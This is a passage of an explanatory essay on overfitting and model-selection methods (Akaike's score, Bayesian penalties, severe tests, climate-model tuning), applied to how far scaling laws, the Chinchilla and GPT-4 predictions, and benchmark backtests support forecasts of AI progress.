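The model with the higher score should predict better. Many textbooks multiply the score by −2, which makes lower scores better but doesn't change how the models rank.

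Norton compares two models of a coin tossed 100 times. In one, the coin is fair and there is nothing to adjust. The other has one adjustable parameter, the chance of heads, which can take any value. The fair-coin model has a log-likelihood of −69.31 whatever the result. If 55 tosses land heads, the adjustable model fits better, with the chance set at 55% and a log-likelihood of −68.81. Akaike's score subtracts one for the parameter, which gives −69.81, so the fair-coin model scores higher. With 42 heads, the adjustable model has a log-likelihood of −68.03 and a score of −69.03, so it scores higher. The fair-coin model has the higher score for anything from 43 to 57 heads.

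The penalty of one per parameter comes from averaging over all the data that the same coin might have produced. On average, a fitted value scores half a point higher than the true value on the tosses used to fit it and half a point lower on fresh tosses, so subtracting one corrects for both. For example, a 42% chance of heads, fitted to a run with 42 heads, scores −72.23 on a fresh run with 55, well below the fair coin's score.

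The same calculation works for the five-year series in the table. If the forecaster knows that the typical measurement error is 0.3, the fourth-degree curve's perfect fit adds about 1.5 points relative to the line, but its three extra parameters subtract 3, so the line scores about 1.5 points higher. If the forecaster believes that the typical error is only 0.1, the perfect fit adds more than 13 points and the curve scores much higher. If the forecaster has to estimate the error from the same five points, the score is useless, because the curve passes through every point, so its estimated error shrinks to zero and its likelihood grows without limit.

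That failure is an extreme case of a more general difficulty. Norton stresses that Akaike's result requires plenty of data and a true process that is one of the versions the model allows. The coin calculation also treats each toss as independent of the others. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, add that the method assumes the process producing the data does not change. Trends in AI capability fit all of these assumptions poorly. The trends often rest on few data points, and successive AI models share code, training data, staff and investors, so when one does unusually well by luck, the next often does too.

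Dependence of this kind makes a fit look better than it is. Suppose someone writes down each of the 100 coin tosses four times and counts them as 400 tosses with 220 heads. The adjustable model's lead in fit grows from 0.5 to 2 points, while the penalty stays at one. That model, which treats the coin as biased, now has the better Akaike score, even though there are no new tosses. Real AI systems are not copies of each other, but treating them as fully independent is a mistake in the same direction.

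The assumption that the truth is among the candidates matters most for a forecast. Norton mentions that critics have found cases in which Akaike's score picks a hypothesis that extrapolates badly, and replies that this is to be expected if the true hypothesis is not one of the options. A better score can be misleading, as in the choice between an exponential and a logistic curve. Early in a trend, the two fit almost equally well, but the logistic has an extra parameter for its ceiling, so the exponential scores better by about one point. It does so because early data contain so little information about the ceiling, which is no reason to think that there isn't one.

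Other methods give somewhat different answers. The Bayesian Information Criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. For 100 tosses that is 2.3 instead of 1, so it keeps the fair coin for anything from 40 to 60 heads, including 42, where Akaike's score does not. In cross-validation, a researcher fits the model to part of the data, predicts the part left out, and repeats this with different parts. This makes fewer assumptions, but if the researcher leaves out years at random, most of them will lie between years that stayed in, so the method tests how well a curve fills gaps rather than how well it extends into the future.

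### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, used Akaike's result to work out when a successful prediction deserves extra credit. They imagined two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a model from the first part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds a model from all of it. Hitchcock and Sober asked whose model we should expect to do better on data that neither scientist has seen.

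If the two models are identical, they will do equally well, however each scientist got there. If they differ but we can inspect them, we can calculate both scores and choose the model with the higher one, so the history of their construction again adds nothing. If both scientists use Akaike's score to choose their curves, Annie's should even be the better one, because she chose it with more data.

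Penny has the advantage when we can't see the models. If we know only that each scientist drew a curve exactly through the data she had, both probably overfitted, but Penny cannot have overfitted data she did not yet have. If we know nothing about how either chose her curve, Penny's successful prediction is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all modellers guard against overfitting, and that these careful modellers predict new data well 80% of the time, compared with 10% for careless ones. After Penny's success, the chance that she was careful rises from 50% to 89%, while the chance for Annie stays at 50%.

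Syrjänen notes that critics have attacked this argument from both sides. The philosopher Lee thinks it applies in even fewer cases than Hitchcock and Sober claimed, and sees no good reason to accept the second of the two probability inequalities it relies on. Lee also finds that the argument has a surprising implication in favour of accommodation. Apart from Lee's objection, the size of Penny's advantage depends on how common overfitting is. If 95% of modellers are careful, her success raises the chance that she was careful to just over 99%, and the extra data behind Annie's model could easily outweigh those four points.

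Douglas and Magnus think the argument applies more widely. They say scientists are often unsure in practice whether the assumptions behind Akaike's score hold, so a successful prediction can reassure them even when they can examine the model. Syrjänen answers that extra data can also reassure them, since a model is less likely to fit noise in a larger sample, and that new data are valuable partly because somebody else collected them. In one example, a model that estimates people's ages from brain scans had an error of about four years in cross-validation within the original data, but about twice that on scans from another country and a different scanner. The second set of scans would have been informative whether the researchers had predicted them or fitted the model to them.

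Syrjänen's remedy is harder to apply to AI. A psychologist can recruit more subjects, but a forecaster who wants data on more leading AI models has to wait for companies to build them. The new data can then also be used to test whatever the forecaster has already published.

### The price of flexibility

Bayesian reasoning penalises flexible models without counting parameters. The calculation in Steele and Werndl treats a model with adjustable parameters as a family of specific versions, one for each setting. The probability that the family gives to the data is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each was before the data came in:

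P(data | model) = sum over versions of P(data | version) × P(version | model)

In Howson's example from the last section, the outcome favored a rigid hypothesis over a flexible one by a factor of 10. The rigid hypothesis implied the outcome, while the flexible one, with ten equally likely settings, gave it a probability of only 10%. If the rigid hypothesis had instead given the outcome a probability of 90%, the factor would be 9, even though the flexible hypothesis would fit slightly better once adjusted to match the outcome perfectly.

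The outcome still favors the flexible model by 10 to 1 over a third view that gave that outcome only a 1% probability. The penalty for flexibility also depends on how much anyone knew about the parameter beforehand. If independent evidence had already put 60% on the setting that turned out to be right, the flexible model would have given the outcome 60%, and the fixed rival's advantage would shrink from a factor of 9 to 1.5.

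The same data can set a model's parameters and also support the model over a rival. Worrall held that data used to set a parameter support only the version with that parameter value, not the core theory. Steele and Werndl argue that this does not hold in general. Their example compares a straight line, y = at + b, with a quadratic, y = at² + b, where a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Both families have two parameters and 16 versions, so neither is more flexible.

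Suppose we are comparing lines with quadratics, and all the versions within each family are equally plausible at the start. We then measure y as 3, 5 and 7 at times t = 1, 2 and 3, with a typical error of one unit. Among the lines, y = 2t + 1 fits exactly and ends up with a probability of 57%, while the next best, y = t + 3, gets 21%. The closest quadratic, y = t² + 1, misses the last measurement by three units. Averaged over all their versions, the lines gave these measurements about 250 times the probability that the quadratics did. The three measurements therefore favour a line over a quadratic by about 250 to 1, and the same calculation uses them to estimate the line's slope and height.

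Steele and Werndl do rule out counting the same evidence twice. In their example, a detective finds an expensive earring at a murder scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most likely culprit. The detective cannot then cite the earring as a further reason to suspect her. If the earring favours her guilt by 9 to 1, using it twice would give 81 to 1. A forecaster makes this mistake by choosing an exponential because it fits the data, treating it as the natural starting assumption, and then citing the same fit as confirmation.

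### Choices that nobody counts

A forecaster who fits a trend also chooses when the series starts, which AI systems to include, what family of curves to use and how to measure error. None of these choices appears in the final equation, but each can change the fit, so each can act as a free parameter.

Norton shows that a parameter can be hidden by fixing it at its best-fitting value. If a two-parameter model is redefined with one parameter fixed this way, the new model fits exactly as well but has only one free parameter. It therefore gets a better Akaike score, although only the description has changed. Norton calls this an unfair contrivance, but people can do it without meaning to. A forecaster who tries several starting years and then publishes the trend since 2020 has fitted the starting year too, but anyone counting parameters will probably count only the slope and height of the trend.

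Hidden choices among five starting years, three rules for including systems, four curve families and two error measures allow 120 possible analyses. If the forecaster would have published whichever looked best, and all 120 seemed equally reasonable beforehand, the published one started with less than 1% of the total plausibility. That is a penalty of 4.8 on the scale of Akaike's score, about the same as for five extra parameters. This penalty is a rough upper estimate, since many of the analyses would give nearly the same curve.

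Readers can check whether a forecaster's choices produced a result by seeing how much the result changes under different choices. METR's doubling time changed little in the variations that ErnestScribbler tried, which is good evidence that the choices he varied did not produce it. Testing a method on held-back past data is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the forecaster keeps revising the method until it passes.

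### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo focuses on the test instead of the model, and calls a test severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. Severe tests often involve prediction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of her examples in which building a hypothesis from the data has opposite effects.

A teacher averages the SAT scores (from the American university entrance exam) of every student in a class and proposes that the class average is the resulting number. The hypothesis was certain to fit the data because it came entirely from them. Yet the test is as severe as possible, because if the class had a different average, the calculation would have produced a different number. Mayo's point is that a guaranteed fit is worthless only if it was guaranteed whether or not the hypothesis is true, and a procedure can be certain to fit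 any data without giving that guarantee.

Her other example is a study that compared many features of infant care, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to look related by chance. If a researcher checks 20 unrelated pairs, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A hypothesis chosen because it passed has not survived a severe test, even if its result looks impressive. Mayo therefore agrees with the traditional rule in statistics that researchers should state such hypotheses before they see the data. A large data set with few variables would be less of a problem.

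Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for the correlations. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but argues that they express a single idea.

Her account also covers data that researchers throw out. During the 1919 eclipse, two sets of photographs supported general relativity and a third seemed to contradict it. The astronomers rejected the third because they concluded that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They drew that conclusion from the photographs themselves, but Mayo thinks it had passed a severe test of its own. Another philosopher, Hudson, argues that there was historical reason to question it. Forecasters face a similar decision when one AI system falls far from the trend. Leaving it out is easier to defend if there is evidence, besides its distance from the trend, that the measurement went wrong.

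Whether fitting a trend to data weakens the support those data give it depends on what the forecaster claims. A class's average score describes the students whose scores went into it, and is a much weaker basis for a claim about next year's class. Likewise, past measurements can severely test the claim that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They test the claim that the doubling will continue to 2030 much less severely, because a trend that was going to slow down in 2027 could have produced the same measurements.

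### Tuned climate models

Climate scientists have argued about this question for decades because their models contain quantities that they cannot calculate from basic physics. The usual example is the effect of aerosols, small particles from industry and other sources that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. Scientists know little about the physics and chemistry behind this effect, so its size is very uncertain, and they adjust it until the model matches past temperatures, which they call tuning or calibration. Many hold that if they tuned a model to match an observation, the match cannot increase confidence in the model.

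Steele and Werndl reply that good scientists rightly break this rule against using the same data to tune models and to support them. In a 2002 study, Harvey and Kaufmann compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. They varied the aerosol effect and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide to find the combinations that best matched the temperature record. All of the best combinations came from the models with both kinds of influence. The initial range for the aerosol effect was 0 to −3, and the same record narrowed it to 0 to −1.5. Harvey and Kaufmann had therefore used one set of data both to tune the models and to support one type over the other. In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl later called the ban on doing this too crude.

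The philosopher Mathias Frisch disagrees with both sides. In *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), he rejects the ban but defends a weak predictivism, according to which a successful prediction sometimes confirms a climate model more than a fit achieved by tuning does. He published the argument in 2015. He does not want scientists to stop tuning, which his talk *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) takes to be unavoidable.

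One reason for giving prediction extra weight is that tuning can hide mistakes. *Model Tuning in Climate Science* discusses the worry that scientists may be using an adjustable quantity to compensate for an error elsewhere in the model. Suppose a tuned model has a 95% chance of matching past temperatures if its structure is right, and a 90% chance if its structure is wrong and tuning covers up the error. The match then favours the right structure by only 95 to 90. Suppose the model also matches a record that nobody tuned it to, and the chance of this was 70% if the structure is right and 20% if it is wrong. That match favours the right structure by 3.5 to 1. Steele and Werndl's method would give the same ratios, so the practical disagreement is largely about how often tuning covers up errors.

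People can also exaggerate how closely scientists tune their models. When a 2016 article suggested that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to the twentieth-century record, RealClimate (2016), a blog written by climate scientists, pointed out that warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C in one large collection of simulations, which is a wider spread than precise tuning would have left.

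Climate scientists have two large advantages over AI forecasters. First, physics limits how far they can adjust their models. Harvey and Kaufmann based their starting range for the aerosol effect on physical considerations, so they could not tune it to just any value that fit the data. AI forecasters have no comparable theory that limits the doubling time of AI capabilities to five to nine months and rules out three or thirty. Second, climate scientists can check a model against many variables at once. Harvey and Kaufmann used average surface temperature, the temperature of each hemisphere and the difference between the hemispheres, and other researchers have added ocean temperatures. A setting that gives the right global average by accident may well get one of the others wrong. An AI trend usually has one number for each system. Scores on other benchmarks provide only a limited extra check,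 because they come from the same systems and tend to rise together.

Even with these advantages, climate scientists disagree about how much a fit to the past supports a forecast. Steele and Werndl describe researchers who think the future climate will be so unlike anything on record that past data can't be used to tune or confirm a model of it. Current models are also wrong about absolute surface temperatures by several degrees in many regions, though they do better on changes in temperature. Some scientists suspect that the models leave out processes that will matter later. The data may favour one model over another without making either likely, because the truth may be something nobody has modelled, and nobody can say how probable the data would be under an unknown model. AI forecasters have the same problem, with less theory to help them judge how much probability to leave for curves they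 haven't thought of.

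## How much support have scaling laws earned?

Scaling laws have had more direct tests than most AI forecasts. A developer can fit a scaling law to small models, then train a much larger one to see whether the law holds. The developer also controls the experiment, unlike a climate scientist or someone who extends a trend across models from many companies.

Most scaling laws for language models predict loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

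### The formula and its five constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and described their losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The developer chooses the model's size, N, and the number of tokens in the training text, D. N is the number of internal values that training adjusts. AI researchers also call these values parameters, but a model has billions of them and they are not the formula's free parameters. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The researchers fitted E, A, B, α and β to the results of their runs.

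The formula has only five constants, fitted to more than 400 runs, so it had little room to fit noise. But Hoffmann and colleagues also chose how strongly the fit should discount outlying runs, and they report that weaker discounting gave poor predictions for larger runs they had held out. If those larger runs guided the choice, the formula's agreement with them is partly accommodation, even though the fit excluded them.

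The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

For a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two models take about the same compute to train, and the formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller one. The larger model is DeepMind's Gopher, and the smaller is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest fixed budget at which they had compared models of different sizes.

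### Kaplan's advice and the Chinchilla test

Chinchilla was a test because earlier work at OpenAI had led developers to build models like Gopher. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell along smooth power laws as model size grew over six orders of magnitude and compute over eight. From those laws they calculated that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, developers should therefore train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Developers trained GPT-3 and several of the large models that followed it on about 300 billion tokens each.

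Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how the optimal model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Their estimates imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, and that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget.

The two sets of results led to different predictions about which model would do better. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.71 for Gopher and 1.74 for Chinchilla, so Gopher should have been slightly better. They fitted the formula to different text, so only the order of these losses can be compared with that of 1.99 and 1.94. Chinchilla did better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

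DeepMind had also improved the training method between the two models, which may have affected the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP. They trained two models with the same proportions, one with 4.74 billion parameters, about the size Kaplan's law recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, about the size their own law recommended. The smaller model again had the lower final loss.

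### A straight line with the wrong slope

Kaplan's power laws had fitted very well, so other researchers wanted to know how the advice could have been wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used more than 900 training runs to imitate the original setup and then change one thing at a time.

They identified three causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the calculations in a model's final layer, which make up about 10% of the total for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. They had also given every model the same long warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the adjustments gradually get bigger, and small models needed a much shorter one. Finally, they had used settings, such as the amount of text processed before each adjustment, that suited large models better than small ones. On one of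 the two datasets, the results were:

| Setup | Exponent for model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Final layer counted | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The line with the mistaken exponent fits slightly better than the line with the corrected one. (Kaplan's own uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

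This is possible because each mistake affected small models more than large ones, and did so smoothly. Suppose the best model size really grows as C^0.5, and a mistake multiplies the measured size by a factor that grows as C^0.2. The measurements will then follow C^0.7 exactly, forming a straight line on a logarithmic graph. A close fit shows little random noise, but it can't reveal an error that is itself a power law. More runs of the same kind would only have made the wrong exponent look more certain.

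Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They took the Chinchilla formula as true, simulated models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters as Kaplan had, without the embeddings that represent the vocabulary. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In their analysis, the relationship counted this way is not a power law, but a short stretch of it looks like one. DeepMind's prediction was correct, but its explanation of Kaplan's error was partly wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during training, and both groups rejected that explanation.

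Kaplan and colleagues warned in the original paper that their laws contradict each other if extended far enough, because the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below what the slowly growing training data would allow. They put the crossing point at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that it might mark the best performance language models could reach. Chinchilla used nearly that much compute two years later, and GPT-4 used roughly ten to fifty times as much if Epoch AI's estimates are right. At least one of the laws had to fail outside the range of the data, even though the fits showed no problem within it.

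Small models remain a risky basis for these laws. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. They could not find a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Too little tuning may explain why some researchers report that scaling laws fail at small sizes. It also gives defenders of scaling laws an easy excuse, since anyone who fails to find a law may have tuned too little. That excuse deserves credit only if better tuning then improves predictions for models outside the fit, as it did here.

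### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla formula also had problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. Their new constants, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, fitted the recovered data much better than the original ones.

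The difference had two causes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also explains why the third of DeepMind's methods gave a suspiciously narrow range for the model-size exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

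Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into each version of the formula shows how much the corrections matter:

| Constants | Gopher's loss | Chinchilla's loss | Chinchilla's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.06 |
| Published fit, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.05 |
| Refit | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.03 |

Every version of the formula predicts that Chinchilla would perform better, so its success could not have exposed the mistake. But the original fit implies that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with its other two methods, which did not use this formula.

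Chinchilla's success therefore supports the claim that model size and training data should grow at similar rates, but it provides little support for the formula's constants, which anyone extrapolating from the formula needs. The refit supports the formula itself, because much of the apparent misfit disappeared once the fitting program worked properly.

The shape of the curve has also been tested separately. Kaplan's laws are simpler because they have no E term, which represents the unavoidable loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes fits to the five smallest models in Pythia, an open series, and predictions for the three largest. Without the E term, the fitted law predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the term cut the prediction error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 6% for one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% for the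 other. The extra free parameter improved the extrapolation here, and there was good reason to include it before seeing any data, since Kaplan and colleagues had written that their trends must eventually level off.

The Chinchilla formula may not be the best one, either. On one large set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), it has an R² of 0.995 and a rival formula has 0.998. Despite the small difference in R², the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the rival's when both were extended to bigger models. But in the most distant extrapolation from the same full set, the two did about equally well.

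Power laws also appear when models learn something simpler than language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law fits nearly as good as those for language in models that learned to predict random walks, in which each step is a random move from the current position. Since a smooth fall in loss is about as likely whether a model is learning language or random walks, it is weak evidence that the model is becoming intelligent.

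### Predictions before the large run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports the best-known scaling-law prediction made before the result. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the unavoidable loss, to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code, was very close to the prediction.

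OpenAI also predicted the share of GPT-4's attempts that would pass on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. This time it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it registered its predictions before training finished. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI plotted the results for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

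OpenAI therefore fixed the predictions in advance, but outsiders learned of them only in March 2023, together with the results. The report does not give GPT-4's size or training compute, and its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation from it. The method also works only on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes problems that small models cannot solve at all, which are the ones where a large model might show a new ability.

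OpenAI's report does not list every prediction the company made, so readers cannot tell whether it left out some that failed. Some disclosures do count in OpenAI's favour. It reported the miss on the easiest problems, said that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and described a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

An invented example shows why a list of all the predictions a company made would matter. Suppose a prediction has a 90% chance of being accurate if performance scales predictably, and a 20% chance if it does not. One success on a prediction announced in advance favours predictable scaling by 4.5 to 1. If a company instead makes five independent predictions and publishes only one that succeeded, it will almost certainly have a success to publish if performance scales predictably, and will have one 67% of the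 time if it doesn't. The published success then favours predictable scaling by only about 1.5 to 1. Selective publication is a bigger concern for the coding result than for the loss result, because there are many tasks and groups of problems to choose from, while final loss is the obvious thing to predict.

Some more recent tests give figures that others can check. Delphi is a series of 88 training runs by the Marin community, an open-model group, all with the same basic recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods that use the 81 smaller runs to predict the seven largest, one of which used 333 times as much compute as any of the 81. The forecast the Delphi team made beforehand was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. The Delphi team's success therefore supports its own method more than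 the Chinchilla formula. The best method in the comparison was off by 0.009, but its inventors developed it after the Delphi results were known, so its score is less impressive than the same score would be for a forecast made beforehand.

Scaling laws have passed similar tests outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes one for models of particle-physics data. That law predicted the losses of five later models to within 0.66%, though they were trained with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. Together these results are strong evidence against the view that such curves merely describe small models well.

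### From loss to tasks

People care about what a model can do, not about its loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) identifies one reason scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A question counts as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the three wrong answers 5%, 3% and 2%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 20% but gives one of the wrong answers 25%. The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer, but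 its score on this question is 0 instead of 1. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

The study covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer with the other options reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer simply as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Giving partial credit with a standard measure called the Brier score did not restore it.

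Even when researchers forecast from loss, scores on many tasks don't improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another. The BoolQ task appeared to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

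The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and measures how well a simple curve fit the results, not how well it predicted larger models' results, so it is not a general success rate for scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, the figure is a good reason not to assume that an untested task will behave like the 18 that scaled smoothly.

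Researchers disagree about how closely loss and ability are tied. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical loss that performed quite differently, and cases in which translation got worse while loss kept falling. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same. Both claims can be true if the differences in ability come mostly from the data. But companies often change their training data, which limits how much the second finding can help forecast their future models.

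Even a reliable link between loss and score would magnify errors. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the Delphi models to test a two-step forecast, first from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. The second step fitted well, but small errors in predicted loss led to poor predictions of accuracy. The Delphi models had also been through only the first stage of training, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Developers usually train models further before releasing them, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can change scores substantially without changing the compute used in the first stage.

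### Reinforcement learning

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to good results more likely. Its scaling laws usually predict the share of tasks a model will pass, which cannot exceed 100%, so researchers often fit S-shaped curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. It also reports that a method that performs better with little compute can perform worse with a lot.

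*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising at a steady rate each time compute doubles. When fitted to only the first 200 steps of training, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total compute, and the steadily rising curve increasingly overestimated the scores. It is just as difficult to choose between an exponential and a logistic curve early in a trend, but here the researchers could test the choice by training for longer. Scores on mathematics followed the predictions, while scores on coding and planning, which were further from the training tasks, followed them less reliably.

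*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further and argues that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. One difference from ordinary training on text is that the data change as the model learns. These results are also about training compute, so they do not test predictions about test-time compute (the computation a model performs while working on an answer), which need their own curves and held-out results.

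### How far the tests reach

The tests differ greatly in how far they went beyond the data used for fitting:

| Prediction | Compute relative to the runs used for fitting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000 times | very close, but no figures published |
| GPT-4's coding score | at least 1,000 times | close for most groups of problems, too high for the easiest |
| Loss of the largest Delphi runs | up to 333 times | average error of 0.018 |
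| Chinchilla beats Gopher | about 190 times | correct |
| Loss of particle-physics models | up to 113 times | largest error of 0.66% |
| Scores after reinforcement learning | about 2 times | good for mathematics, less reliable for coding and planning |

The claim that has passed the most severe tests is that loss keeps falling along a smooth, flattening curve if developers hold the training recipe fixed and tune it well. Public evidence supports this across a few-hundred-fold range of compute, and GPT-4 extends the range to 10,000-fold if we trust OpenAI's account. The claim that model size and data should grow at similar rates has also done well, because it predicted results better than a specific rival in direct comparisons and still held after errors in the work behind it were corrected. Predictions of scores on particular tasks have a much weaker record, so anyone relying on one should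 first check that the task has scaled smoothly in a similar setup.

A fixed recipe is a serious limitation for longer forecasts. In Aschenbrenner's projection, for example, about half of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, which change the recipe and therefore the constants in the formula. A scaling law fitted to today's models can't predict how quickly researchers will find those improvements. That half of the projection relies on a separate trend over time, which GPT-4's success doesn't directly support.

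## What do tests on past data show about benchmark forecasts?

A company can check a scaling law by training a larger model, but a forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores has to wait for other people to release their models. Forecasters usually run a backtest instead, in which they pick a past date, make a forecast from the data available then, and compare it with what happened next.

### How a backtest works

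Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% at the end of 2021, 30% in 2022, 41% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. A forecaster chooses the end of 2023 as the cut-off and fits a curve to only the first three scores. An exponential fits them to within about one point, but it gives 60% for 2024, ten points too high.

The forecaster needs simple baselines to judge that error. Assuming the score would stay at 41% gives an error of nine points, and assuming it would rise by as much as it did the year before gives an error of only two. The exponential does worse than both baselines, despite its excellent fit. The forecaster then moves the cut-off to the end of 2024, refits the curve and forecasts 2025. The exponential now gives 72%, an error of 15 points, while assuming a repeat of the previous year's gain again gives an error of two.

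A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand because the forecaster already knows the outcome. Anyone who designs a method in 2026 knows that benchmark scores rose quickly after 2024 and will probably drop ideas that would have missed the rise, so the method is partly shaped by the same scores used to test it.

Backtests can also mislead when the questions are chosen after the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines backtests of AI systems that forecast world events. Suppose a system is tested in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. If it can work out the test date, it can rule out "yes", because that answer could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial for this kind of reason. The paper also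 describes survivorship bias. Companies that close get less news coverage, so people who write questions from old news rarely ask about their later revenue.

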